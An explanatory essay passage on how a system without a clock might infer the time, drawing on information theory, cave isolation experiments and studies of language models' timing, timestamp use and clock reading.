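Unlimited data of one kind may also fail to answer a question that a little data of another kind would answer. Suppose that stress, poor sleep and headaches tend to occur together. Stress may cause poor sleep, which causes headaches, or headaches may cause poor sleep, which causes stress. A short calculation by Xie shows that a chain of probabilities from X through Y to Z is also a chain from Z through Y to X. Xie does not discuss causes, but it follows that both accounts can predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of the three complaints. We therefore could not work out which account is right from a list of who has which complaints, however long the list is and whoever analyses it.

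An experiment could settle the matter by adding information that the original list left out. If doctors improved the sleep of randomly chosen patients, the first account predicts fewer headaches but just as much stress, and the second predicts less stress but just as many headaches. Knowing which complaint came first, which the list also left out, might help too.

### Where thinking can replace data

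All these limits concern information that the system does not have. But the data processing inequality also applies to information that is in the input but that nobody could extract in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even though we can't read them. Two systems can therefore extract very different amounts of information from the same input, and a system that computes more can sometimes work with weaker data.

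The planted clique problem shows this trade clearly. For every pair among 10,000 people, we toss a fair coin to decide whether the two know each other. Then somebody secretly chooses a smaller group and introduces all its members to one another. We get the full list of who knows whom and have to find the group. A set of people who all know each other is called a clique, and this one is called planted because somebody created it deliberately.

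Some cliques arise by chance. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of such problems, gives the size of the largest chance clique among n people as about 2 log₂ n, which is roughly 27 for 10,000 people. This is only the leading term, and a direct count gives about 21. If the planted group has only 15 members, the list will contain, on average, more than 10¹⁶ chance cliques of the same size. Nothing in the list distinguishes the planted one, so even someone who had examined every clique would have to pick at random.

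(Wein adds that he knows of a proof of the exact threshold only for the related problem of telling whether there is a planted group at all, though he expects it to hold for finding the members too.)

No clique of 50 would arise by chance, so the list determines who belongs to a planted group of that size. We could find the members by checking every possible group of 50, but there are about 10¹³⁵ of them, and *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) notes that exhaustive search has to go through them all. Finding 27 people who all know each other would be enough, since they would almost certainly belong to the planted group, but there are still about 10⁸⁰ groups of 27 to check.

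The problem becomes easy when the group has several hundred members. An ordinary person in this network knows about 5,000 others, give or take about 50. A member of a planted group of 500 knows about 5,250, so we can find most of the group just by counting acquaintances. In smaller groups, the excess is too small to notice in any one person. More refined methods combine the slight excesses of all the members and work for groups down to roughly √n members, which here is 100.

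Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When the group has between about 2 log₂ n and roughly √n members, exhaustive search can find it but no known fast method can. The upper limit is only approximate, which matters when n is only 10,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) presents a fast method for groups of about 0.33√n, or 33 people. The results describe what happens as n grows, so they are not guaranteed to hold for a network of exactly 10,000. But a network this small leaves little room for a hard case, and clever shortcuts might deal with most of it. Among 100 million people, the gap is much wider. The lower threshold is about 53 people, while √n is 10,000 and Kunisky and Mao's method needs about 3,300.

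Their results also show how much computing it takes to replace data. They can find groups of about 0.30√n in roughly n^2.37 steps, and groups half as large in roughly n^3.25. For 100 million people, halving the group from about 3,000 to 1,500 takes roughly ten million times as many steps. The smaller group affects the list less, and the extra computing makes up for that. The same method can find groups of any fixed fraction of √n, but the power of n keeps rising as the fraction gets smaller.

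Nobody has proved that the middle range is hard. Wein explains that a large class of fast methods, which includes counting triangles and other small patterns, provably fails in a certain sense for groups much smaller than √n. Since this class covers most of the best tools for such problems, he thinks a fast method for smaller groups would need a major breakthrough and may be impossible. A superintelligence might make that breakthrough, which would make the hard cases easy. The breakthrough would not help with the planted group of 15, because the list does not contain the answer.

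Some problems have no hard range. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studies a version in which each pair of people has a noisy number instead of a yes or no. It also finds a gap for planted cliques, assuming an unproved conjecture, but none for several other hidden patterns, such as a star, in which one person is linked to many others. For these patterns, fast methods succeed about as soon as any method could, so a system with far more computing power would have little to gain.

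### Whether computing can create information

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and argue that computing can create new information. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. The rules fit on a page, while the trained program is very large and contains something useful. By the usual measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because everything in it followed from the rules and a short training procedure. Finzi and colleagues think these measures leave out what matters, so they propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

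Their criticism of the usual measures is fair, because no human player could have worked out AlphaZero's strategies from the rules alone. But good strategy in a game follows from its rules, just as the thousandth prime follows from the definition of a prime. The mathematical results in their other example follow from axioms in the same way. With enough computing, a system can discover such things without new data. It can't discover the time like this, because the time doesn't follow from the rules of chess or from any axioms. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a similar case in machine learning, where converting data into a more convenient form lets a model make better predictions. The paper explains that the conversion makes existing information more usable without creating any, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

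### Three cases for a clockless system

For a system without a clock, information about the time may therefore be absent, present but hard to extract, or easy to extract. A device that some banks give their customers can illustrate all three cases. It computes a six-digit code from the time and a secret key, and the code changes every thirty seconds.

Suppose a sealed system receives a single code and knows how such devices work, but does not have the key. For practically any time of day, a vast number of keys would produce this code, so the system can learn essentially nothing about the time from it. This case is like the planted group of 15.

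Now suppose that the system receives twenty codes in a row. If the key is 128 bits long, almost certainly only one combination of key and time would produce all twenty. The codes now contain enough information to determine the time, but the obvious way to find it is to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, each with every possible starting time. If the designers did their work well, no method is much faster. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the design that everyone else had missed, and it could then work out the time from digits that look random to us. With the key, an ordinary computer could find the time in a moment.

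It can be difficult to tell whether information is absent from data or only hard to extract. Encrypting a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once leaves no information about the message except its length. Encrypting a long message with a short key can leave enough information to recover all of it, at least in principle. The two encrypted texts look the same to a codebreaker who has made no progress. Without a proof like the one for the two clocks, repeated failure to infer something from data is therefore weak evidence that the data do not contain it. The possibility that a superintelligence might succeed where people have failed is also no reason to think that the information is there.

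## Working out the time from indirect evidence

Almost everything in the world changes with time, so a system without a clock might work out the time from many kinds of evidence. People who expect a superintelligence to know the time anyway only have to claim that it would notice some of this evidence and know enough to interpret it. Keeping such a system ignorant of the time would mean removing every clue, which is hard even when the subject is a person. In 1938, the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman moved into Mammoth Cave to get away from signs of the time of day. According to *Timeless spaces*, a history of such experiments, these signs included light, changes in temperature and "society", which covered traffic noise, working hours and the availability of food.

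A computer that has lost its clock may still have indirect evidence of the time, such as a steady internal process, messages from people who know the date, and a large amount of stored information from before the loss.

### Counting an internal process

The simplest replacement for a clock is a steady internal process whose cycles the system can count. A quartz clock, for example, counts the vibrations of a small crystal, usually 32,768 a second.

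A small error in a clock's rate adds up. Suppose a crystal vibrates too slowly by 20 parts per million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock loses 86,400 × 0.00002 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day, or about 10.5 minutes a year. If the error were 1.7 seconds in a random direction each day, most of it would cancel out, and the clock would typically be about half a minute off after a year. A system with one crystal and no outside contact could not determine which kind of error it had. Adding a second crystal would show how much the two differed, but not which was right.

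Even the steady error is small for many purposes. If somebody set this clock correctly and sealed it in a box with a power supply, it would be about 17.5 hours slow after a century, so a computer in the box could still calculate the date to within a day.

Counting a computer's own operations is usually much less reliable. If other work on the machine slows the program to 10 percent below its expected speed, the count loses 2.4 hours a day. If somebody suspends the program overnight, the count resumes in the morning from where it stopped. Intelligence helps with some of these problems. For example, a crystal's rate depends slightly on its temperature, so a system with a thermometer could work out a correction. But it could not correct for a suspension that left no trace.

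### Traces in the input

The messages a system receives can also contain evidence of the time. If a user pastes in a letter dated March 3, the current date is probably March 3 or later, but the letter may be years old. "Merry Christmas" narrows the date to a few weeks, but not to a particular year.

A greeting such as "good morning" is evidence of the hour but not of the date. If people use it only between 5 a.m. and noon, and equally often throughout, it narrows the time to seven of the day's 24 hours, which is a gain of about 1.8 bits of information. But the greeting refers to the sender's local time, so a system that does not know whether the sender is in Lisbon or Tokyo learns very little from it about the time anywhere else.

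A more capable system could find clues to the date that most people would miss. Prices, slang and the version numbers in error messages change over time, so a system that knows how they have changed can use them to estimate when a message was written. These clues can mislead, because the user may be quoting an old document or writing a novel set in 2031. Several independent clues that agree are much better evidence than any one of them.

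### Estimating the date from a knowledge cutoff

Even without such clues, a language model can estimate the date from its stored knowledge. Suppose the estimate starts from a known knowledge cutoff and uses two assumptions: the developer released the model between 4 and 8 months after the cutoff, with every moment in that range equally likely, and people use it evenly over the 12 months after its release. The number of months since the cutoff is then the delay before release plus the time since release.

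The delay averages 6 months and the time since release also averages 6, so the expected date is 12 months after the cutoff. We can find a 90 percent interval as follows:

1. The earliest possible date is 4 months after the cutoff, and the latest is 8 + 12 = 20 months after it.
2. The probability per month rises steadily from zero at 4 months to 1/12 at 8 months. It stays at 1/12 until 16 months and then falls steadily to zero at 20.
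3. For any x between 4 and 8, the probability that the present date is less than x months after the cutoff is therefore (x − 4)²/96.
4. This probability reaches 5 percent at x = 4 + √4.8 ≈ 6.2. The distribution is symmetrical about 12, so the last 5 percent begins at about 17.8.

The model can therefore be 90 percent confident that the date is about 6 to 18 months after its cutoff. If it assumed that no time had passed since the cutoff, it would be a year behind on average.

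The estimate is only as accurate as its assumptions. GPT-Live-1 came out more than eleven months after its cutoff. If people use it evenly over the following year, the average date of use will be about 17 months after the cutoff, and the estimate will be about five months too early. The model's training data could not have included the actual delay, because they ended before its release. The model could, however, have used the delays of earlier models to allow for a wider range.

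Suppose a user mentions an earthquake that clearly happened after the model's cutoff. This changes the estimated date only a little, because the estimate was already well past the cutoff. The estimate moves later because new events accumulate, which makes a mention of one more likely as time passes. If the probability of such a mention grows in proportion to the time since the cutoff, the expected date moves from 12 months after the cutoff to about 13.

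An event with a known date can be far more informative. Suppose the model learned in training that a championship final was scheduled for exactly 12 months after its cutoff, and the user mentions who won. This rules out every earlier date. Those dates held half of the original probability, so the remark provides 1 bit, as much as the light sensor did about the time of day. If the user says the final was last night, the model can work out the date, provided the final took place on schedule.

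| What the model has | Expected months after the cutoff | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff and assumptions only | 12 | 6.2 to 17.8 |
| Also a mention of a new event of unknown date | 13.1 | 7.1 to 18.3 |
| Instead, the result of a final held at 12 months | 15.1 | 12.3 to 18.5 |
| The same result, and the final was "last night" | 12 | that day |

The third row assumes that people are equally likely to mention the result at any time after the final. In practice, they mention it most often right afterwards, so the best estimate would be somewhat earlier.

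Even in the last row, the hour remains uncertain, because release schedules and the dates of finals are the same whether the user writes at noon or at midnight. The model might reasonably give more probability to the hours when most people are awake, but a much better estimate would require a different kind of clue, such as "good morning" from a user whose location is known.

### People without clocks

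People have also tried living without clocks. On July 16, 1962, the French geologist Michel Siffre went down into a glacial cave in the Alps for two months without a watch. He could telephone scientists on the surface, who recorded the time of each call but never told him. Spalding reports in *The Man Who Went Into A Cave* (2025) that when they told Siffre on September 14 that the experiment was over, he thought it was August 20, having undercounted his 60 days underground by 25.

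He misjudged short periods too. Counting to 120 at what he meant to be one number a second took him five minutes. One explanation for such errors is that people judge seconds by an internal pacemaker whose rate changes with the time of day and how long they have been awake. But in *Modeling circadian and sleep-homeostatic effects on short-term interval timing*, Späti, Aritake and colleagues (2015) call the mechanism poorly understood.

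Futility Closet's *In the Dark* (2021) quotes Siffre's diary, which describes the same problem over several hours. Siffre wrote of his telephone calls, "If I called an hour earlier, I would still have stated the same figure." He estimated his waking periods at seven hours, but they averaged 14 hours and 40 minutes.

His sleep cycle tracked time much more accurately than his own estimate did. The scientists observed that he slept and woke in a cycle of about 24.5 hours, and his diary records his 57th awakening on the last day. Fifty-seven cycles of 24.5 hours make about 58 days, which would have given him a date of September 12, only two days off. His own date of August 20 implied that he had been going to sleep about every 15 hours, which is strange for a healthy adult.

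This supports those who think that people overlook information they already have. Siffre's diary contained a fairly good calendar, but he did not know that a person without a clock keeps a cycle close to 24 hours, because his stay was one of the experiments that established it. A better reasoner might have doubted the 15-hour cycle even without knowing this. Siffre went underground again in late 1999 and was only three days off when he celebrated the New Year. Experience may have helped him, but one case is not enough to establish that.

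But counting awakenings does not always work. During another long stay in 1972, Siffre's cycle sometimes stretched to 48 hours, with 36 hours awake and 12 asleep, and he could not tell these long days from ordinary ones. If he had counted each as one day, he would have lost a day every time.

### The body clock and the count of days

The German researchers Jürgen Aschoff and Rütger Wever studied the same question under more controlled conditions. According to *Precision Light for the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, they first housed people one at a time in a sealed cellar under a Munich hospital for 8 to 19 days, and later built a soundproof underground bunker. Their first subjects kept a cycle of about 25 hours. Later experiments put the body clock's own period closer to 24 hours.

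The body clock therefore keeps running without daylight, but it drifts. A period of 24.5 hours is about 2 percent too long, an error a thousand times larger than the quartz crystal's. Normally, daylight resets the body clock every day, so the error does not accumulate.

An error of 2 percent would still have put Siffre off by only about a day. People in isolation lose many more days because the body clock produces a daily rhythm but no count of the days. To know the date, a person has to notice each cycle, remember the count and tell a night's sleep from a nap.

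Sleep can also fall out of step with the body's other rhythms. *Stories from a life studying circadian rhythms and sleep* describes a bunker subject whose sleep-wake cycle lengthened to 33.4 hours while their body temperature kept a roughly daily rhythm. Someone who lived like this for thirty days and counted sleeps would count only about 22. Counting temperature cycles with a thermometer would have given a better estimate, but few people would think to do that.

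The errors also don't always go in the same direction. *Human Physiology During Exposure to the Cave Environment*, a review, describes a man who spent six months in isolation. After ten days, the time between his awakenings had reached 45 hours, and he estimated his period of activity at 50 hours. His awakenings later returned to a roughly daily cycle, but his estimates kept growing. The review also found that cycles differed from exactly 24 hours in all 14 studies that examined them.

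In *Living Without Temporal Cues* (2020), Bonmati-Carrion, Revell and colleagues asked a man who spent nine nights in a bunker in 2018 to estimate the time seven times a day. In constant dim light, his bodily rhythms had periods of between 24 and 25 hours. He always thought it was earlier than it was, and his average error grew from 40 minutes in the first days to more than four hours near the end of the dim phase. The average error fell to half an hour after the researchers began waking him at six each morning.

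The man had said that he normally slept until six. By the end of the dim phase he was waking at almost ten, so he would have been about four hours off if he still assumed that he woke at six. But this cannot fully explain his errors, because he had also slept until after 8:30 on the first mornings, when his estimates were much better. The study, done for a television documentary, followed only one person, so it gives little idea of how other people would do.

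The Spanish athlete Beatriz Flamini spent far longer without a clock. She entered a cave near Motril in November 2021, planning to stay for 500 days, and came out on April 14, 2023. She thought she had been there for 160 or 170 days, about a third of the true figure, according to NHPR's *A Spanish athlete spent 500 days alone in a cave — for science* (2023). A technical problem had forced her to spend eight days in a tent around day 300, but she had no contact with anyone that would have told her the date.

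Flamini said she stopped counting on day 65, according to Inquirer News' *Spanish athlete emerges into daylight after 500 days in cave*. Her count was already unreliable by then. When one video was filmed, she thought it was day 19 but had been underground for almost twice as long. She considered using her menstrual cycle as a calendar, but it was too irregular, and her underarm hair did not seem to grow.

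The Scientific American essay *Did Time Tick Slower for a Woman Who Spent 500 Days Alone* suggests that people judge long periods partly by how many memories they have formed. Flamini had few new experiences in the cave, so her stay would have seemed short. If this is right, her memory worked like a clock that ran slow when little happened.

Her supplies could have given her better evidence of the time. Her support team counted 1,000 litres of water, which would last 500 days at two litres a day. If she had recorded how much she used, she could have made a good estimate of the time without any sense of it. But she would have had to start the record early and keep it up, because she could not have worked out the amount on the last day by reasoning alone.

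### Whether an internal clock is a sense

When a system tells the time from a crystal or a bodily rhythm inside it, it is not obvious whether it has used an input. A prisoner in a sealed cell clearly gets the time by looking at a clock on the wall. If we build the same clock into a computer and connect it to a program, the program also gets a reading that it could not have produced by reasoning. This suggests that an internal oscillator, a part that repeats the same movement at a steady rate, is a kind of sense, even though it is inside the system.

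One reason to disagree is that senses respond to what is outside. If the lights in a room go out, what we see changes, but a well-sealed crystal would keep vibrating the same way if everything outside its box disappeared. A traveller who flies from London to Tokyo may be awake in the middle of the night because her body clock still follows London time. The body clock measures how much time has passed, and only daylight and other outside cues adjust it to Tokyo time.

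The second view fits the definition of an input channel better, so the crystal's ticking is not input, although setting the clock was. But this does not show that a system could find the time by reasoning alone, because a crystal in the same box would not help a program that could not read it.

Time is also an unusual example because it passes inside a sealed box as well as outside. The weather in London occurs only outside the box, so even excellent timekeeping by a sealed system would give us little reason to expect it to know other facts about the outside world.

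Both sides can therefore agree on what happened and still cite the same success as evidence for their view. If a model works out the date from its training cutoff and a remark about last night's final, one side can point out that it did so without a clock, and the other that the remark came from someone who knew when the final was.

Those who hold that every system is limited by its inputs must accept that a system may be able to tell the time without a clock, or even without any current input. They must also accept that a better reasoner can sometimes get a much better answer from the same evidence, as Siffre could have done from his diary.

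A superintelligence without a clock would need another source of information about the time, and the source it found might be good enough to work out the date but not the hour.

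## What language models do without a clock

We can list everything that affects a language model's answer, which we can't do for a person in a cave. The software divides the context into tokens and gives each one a position number. The model uses the tokens, their positions and a large set of numbers fixed in training to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again.

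None of this depends on how much time has passed. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out that positions represent the order of tokens, not elapsed time. If a user types "start" and, in the next message, "stop", the word "stop" has the same position whether the user sent it after five seconds or five hours.

The model also does nothing while it waits. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish an active state, which lasts from the arrival of a message to the end of the reply, from a standby state without any computation. When the next message arrives, the model works out its reply from the text of the conversation. The same context therefore gives the same probabilities a second later or a year later, as long as nobody has changed the model. (Rounding errors can vary slightly with how busy the servers are, which does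 depend on the hour, but this is hardly a usable clock.)

During a reply, the number of tokens written grows with time, but as with the candle, it gives the elapsed time only if the rate is known. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over a network and 20 seconds on a home computer. The rate could therefore be anything from 20 to 100 milliseconds per token, and the context does not normally include it. If the server stopped for an hour between two words, the model would continue the sentence as though there had been no pause.

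Voice models like GPT-Live are a partial exception, because slices of sound keep reaching them at a steady rate during a silence.

### Estimating how long its own work takes

Garikaparthi tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, can predict how long they take to do a task. The 68 tasks ranged from a one-line program to a short story. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need, and Garikaparthi then measured the time from the request to the end of the response.

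GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The open models tended to underestimate, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration. The OpenAI models' estimates rose somewhat with the actual times, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Garikaparthi attributes this to the models having learned which tasks call for long responses. The smaller models' estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

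Six further tasks required several steps and the use of tools. GPT-5 completed all six. Garikaparthi reports its errors as ratios, which correspond to roughly these estimates:

| Job | Actual time | GPT-5's estimate before | GPT-5's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 seconds | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Debug a project | 44 seconds | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Analyse data | 41 seconds | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
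| Build a command-line tool | 75 seconds | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Reorganise old code | 67 seconds | 8 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Write a set of tests | 57 seconds | 25 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

Garikaparthi summarises the advance estimates as 5 to 10 times off, which fits five of these six jobs but not GPT-4o's advance estimates, which ranged from 0.4 to 15 times the actual duration. GPT-4o failed at four of the jobs. Each ran for just over ten minutes, so a time limit probably ended them. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that these runs had taken 30 seconds or less.

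The models most likely answer in minutes because they learned about durations from text by and about people. People often write in tutorials and forum posts how long a job took them. These texts can't include how long a new model will take, because people wrote them before the model existed and before anyone had chosen its hardware. A model without information about its own speed can still produce the kind of answer that usually follows a question about how long a task will take. ChatGPT probably invented the times for Husk's mile in the same way.

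GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too long at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to the tasks taking longer when GPT-5 reasoned more, which brought the actual times closer to the estimates.

A single measurement may have helped more. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 do five tasks, told it how far off its estimate had been on one of them, and then gave it five new tasks. Its estimates went from an average of 13.2 times too long to 2.3 times too long. The new tasks were different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the correction. GPT-5 was still off by a factor of 2 to 4 on individual tasks, so Garikaparthi suggests the remaining errors have a cause beyond missing knowledge. But even a perfect reasoner would make some errors, because it can't learn much from one measurement about how long other tasks will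 take.

### Which of two tasks takes longer

A model might know which of two tasks takes longer without knowing how long either takes. When Garikaparthi chose pairs of tasks at random, the models ordered the tasks in each pair almost perfectly, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, the four models scored between 46 and 58 percent, about as well as guessing.

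In 11 of these pairs, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a simple programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which was labeled "trivial", took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3 percent of the time, so Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged duration by difficulty.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With four models, the chance that at least one would score so low by luck is about one in eight, and the other three got 5 or 6 right. The durations in some pairs were also nearly equal, such as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

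Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. Their "Token-Time Hypothesis" is that language models treat tokens as units of time and use the amount of text to infer how much time has passed. They express the relationship as

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

This doesn't work well for the user's messages because their rate varies too much. A user may think for ten minutes and send five words, or paste in a whole report within a second. The model's own output has a much steadier rate, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on that.

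Six open models were shown 300 pairs of chatbot conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. The two responses in each pair differed greatly in length. In the basic version, the prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Other versions added the token counts, or timestamps showing that the shorter response had taken longer, which made it the correct answer.

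| Model | Text only | With token counts | With conflicting timestamps | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

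The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All six models received the same timestamps, but the reasoning models were much better at using them when the text lengths suggested the opposite answer. Better reasoning helped because the timestamps already contained the answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can "perceive the passage of time". Garikaparthi finds that they have "zero temporal proprioception", meaning no sense of their own processing time. These conclusions are less opposed than they sound because the experiments measured different parts of the formula. If the same model writes two responses at the same speed, the rate cancels out, and the response with more tokens took longer. An estimate in seconds also requires the rate, and a model that makes the estimate before it starts writing has to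 predict how many tokens it will write. Both studies found that models are good at comparing two durations when the amounts of text clearly differ.

The comparison also may not involve perceiving time. A person who finds two handwritten letters can infer that the longer one probably took longer to write, without having been there. A more capable model might predict the length of its own output very accurately, but it would still need to learn how fast it was running.

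### Models under time pressure

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a user who is in a hurry. They gave the same six models 2,017 science, mathematics and common-sense questions, with and without a request for a quick answer. The request shortened answers by an average of 10.6 percent on the easiest set and 5.5 percent on the hardest. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier sets, and most models did slightly better on the hardest set.

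The paper calls this "temporal empathy", but a simpler explanation is that "quickly" and "briefly" often appear together in text, a link the paper also discusses. A model could have learned to write less when somebody is in a hurry, without being able to estimate how many seconds that saves.

Their last experiment, BombRush, is a game in which a model has to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it explodes. At each step, the model receives a map, a signal of the bomb's distance and direction, and the seconds left. It then writes out its reasoning and moves one square. The reasoning uses up time at a fixed rate, for example 5 seconds per 500 tokens, so a model that reasons at length about every move gets fewer moves.

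Four models played 100 rounds of each version of the game. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less as the time ran down. Qwen-2.5-72B was brief throughout and changed little. The DeepSeek model wrote much less after the first move, even in a version without a time limit. So some models can adjust their behaviour to a countdown. But the models could read the remaining time at every step, so the game does not test whether they would notice time passing without a clock.

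### Putting the time into the context

The simplest way to give a model the time is to write it into the context, so that its input at noon differs from its input at midnight. A single timestamp at the start of a conversation is out of date if the user comes back the next morning. If every message has a timestamp, the model can also calculate the time between messages, but not how long it has spent on the current reply.

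A clock tool supplies the time only when the model calls it. To time a run, the model has to call it at the start and again at the end. For a ten-minute baking timer, other software has to sound the alarm or start the model again, because the model is not running when the time is up.

A model can also be given the correct date and reject it. Suppose its training data end in 2024, and a user mentions that it is late 2025. Most texts about late 2025 in its training data were forecasts, plans or fiction, so the model may treat the remark as a joke or a test. This would be an error of reasoning, because people can be expected to use a model well after its knowledge cutoff. Web search could help by supplying many independent pages with recent dates, though the model could still treat these as fake.

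Even a model that accepts the time may not use it well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this with a dataset called TicToc. In a typical case, a user asks for a share price, the model looks it up, and the user later asks again. After three seconds the model can probably repeat the old price, but after three hours it should look the price up again. It would not need to look up the radius of the Earth again even after three months.

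The dataset has 1,864 conversations in 76 kinds of situation, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred either a new tool call or a direct answer.

A model's score was the average of two rates: how often it called a tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answered directly when they wanted a direct answer. A model that always called a tool would score 100 percent on the first rate and 0 on the second, averaging 50 percent, the same as guessing.

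Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55 percent. This is to be expected, because removing the timestamps makes the versions with three different gaps identical. A model can still use the fact that share prices change faster than planets, but the text doesn't indicate whether three seconds or three hours have passed.

Timestamps gave the models the information they needed, but no model reached 65 percent. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, including when people thought they shouldn't. Adding the elapsed time to the prompt, as in "2 minutes passed", helped only a few models, and by no more than about 4 percentage points, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 percent of cases, so they seem to have mostly ignored them.

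The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared cases with similar gaps. The models may have treated a higher number of turns as a sign that information was old. This resembles Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but here relying on turns led to worse decisions. The number of turns is an unreliable measure of elapsed time, since a user can exchange thirteen messages in a few minutes or leave for three days after the fourth.

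A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made little difference. More detailed instructions, with examples of when to call a tool, clearly helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but few of the others. Cheng and colleagues then trained several small open models to prefer the choices people had made in 50 of the situations. They report large improvements for all of them when tested on the other 26. The training taught the models to use the timestamps they already had, without giving them new information about how long each gap was.

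### Time as a hidden signal

Siavoshian and colleagues gave a model the elapsed time without writing it in the text. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They left its original weights unchanged and added trainable ones that make up about 0.3 percent of the total. An outside clock supplied the number of seconds since an event, such as the system's last file download.

The system first converts the elapsed time τ into 31 numbers. Thirty of them are sin(τ/T) and cos(τ/T) for 15 values of T, from 2 seconds to a week. The fastest sine and cosine pair repeats about every 13 seconds, and the slowest about every 44 days. The last number, log(1 + τ), keeps growing, so it helps distinguish times at which the other numbers are similar.

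The added parts then use these numbers to adjust the model's internal calculations. If h is the list of numbers that the model has computed for a token at one stage, the adjusted list is

h′ = h + α(γh + β),

where γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α, which training sets, controls how strong the effect is. The operations apply to each number in the list separately. At the start of training, α is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

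In the test, the model had to choose the right action from four options. For example, if a stored file is valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes but refresh it after two hours. Other questions concerned background jobs, deadlines and sessions where the user had been away for a long time. Some questions combined several of these rules.

The model chose correctly 93.1 percent of the time with the hidden signal, 55.1 percent with the signal set to zero, and 33.2 percent when the signal carried the time from another question. When the false time called for a different action and that action was among the options, the model chose it about nine times out of ten. The model was clearly using the signal but could not detect that it was wrong.

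A version of the model trained to use ordinary timestamps did even better, getting 98.9 percent correct. Without that training, the model scored 37.4 percent with a timestamp in the prompt and 37.3 percent without one, so it had to learn to use the time even when the prompt stated it. A larger model might not need such training for rules this simple.

The model also learned a fairly narrow skill. It scored 83.8 percent with time intervals that had not occurred in training, but only 50.7 percent when a rule about usage quotas appeared alone, because in training it had seen such rules only in combination with others. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple checks, since a program that compares the elapsed time with the limit is always right. They also don't claim that the model keeps time itself. The hidden signal is a new input channel, and the clock is still outside the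 model.

### Clocks that models cannot read

A photograph of a clock shows a model the time, but the model may not be able to read it. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of this ability, in September 2025 with 180 clock faces and 11 models. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3 percent of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1 percent. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. Random guesses on a twelve-hour dial would have a median error of three hours, so the best model was getting some information from the pictures.

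ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page describes four kinds of question. A model first has to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. It then has to add or subtract an amount of time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. The Decoder reports that models that read a clock correctly almost always got these calculations right too. The models' main difficulty was locating the hands, not reasoning about time.

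Scores have since risen quickly. On a version of the ClockBench leaderboard that includes Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen 3-VL Instruct ranks first with 39.4 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which GPT-5.4 High scored 50.6 percent. Illingworth reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7 percent by September 2026.

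The score also depends on the choice of clocks. A University of Edinburgh study that predates ClockBench found that models read clock faces correctly about 25 percent of the time (reported by Al-Sibai in *You'll Laugh at This Simple Task AI Still Can't Do*).

The improvement did not require a new kind of input, because the time was already in the pictures. It may have come from stored knowledge about clock faces rather than better reasoning. Illingworth notes that anyone can generate as many labelled pictures of clocks as they like, so developers may have closed part of the gap by training models on more of them.

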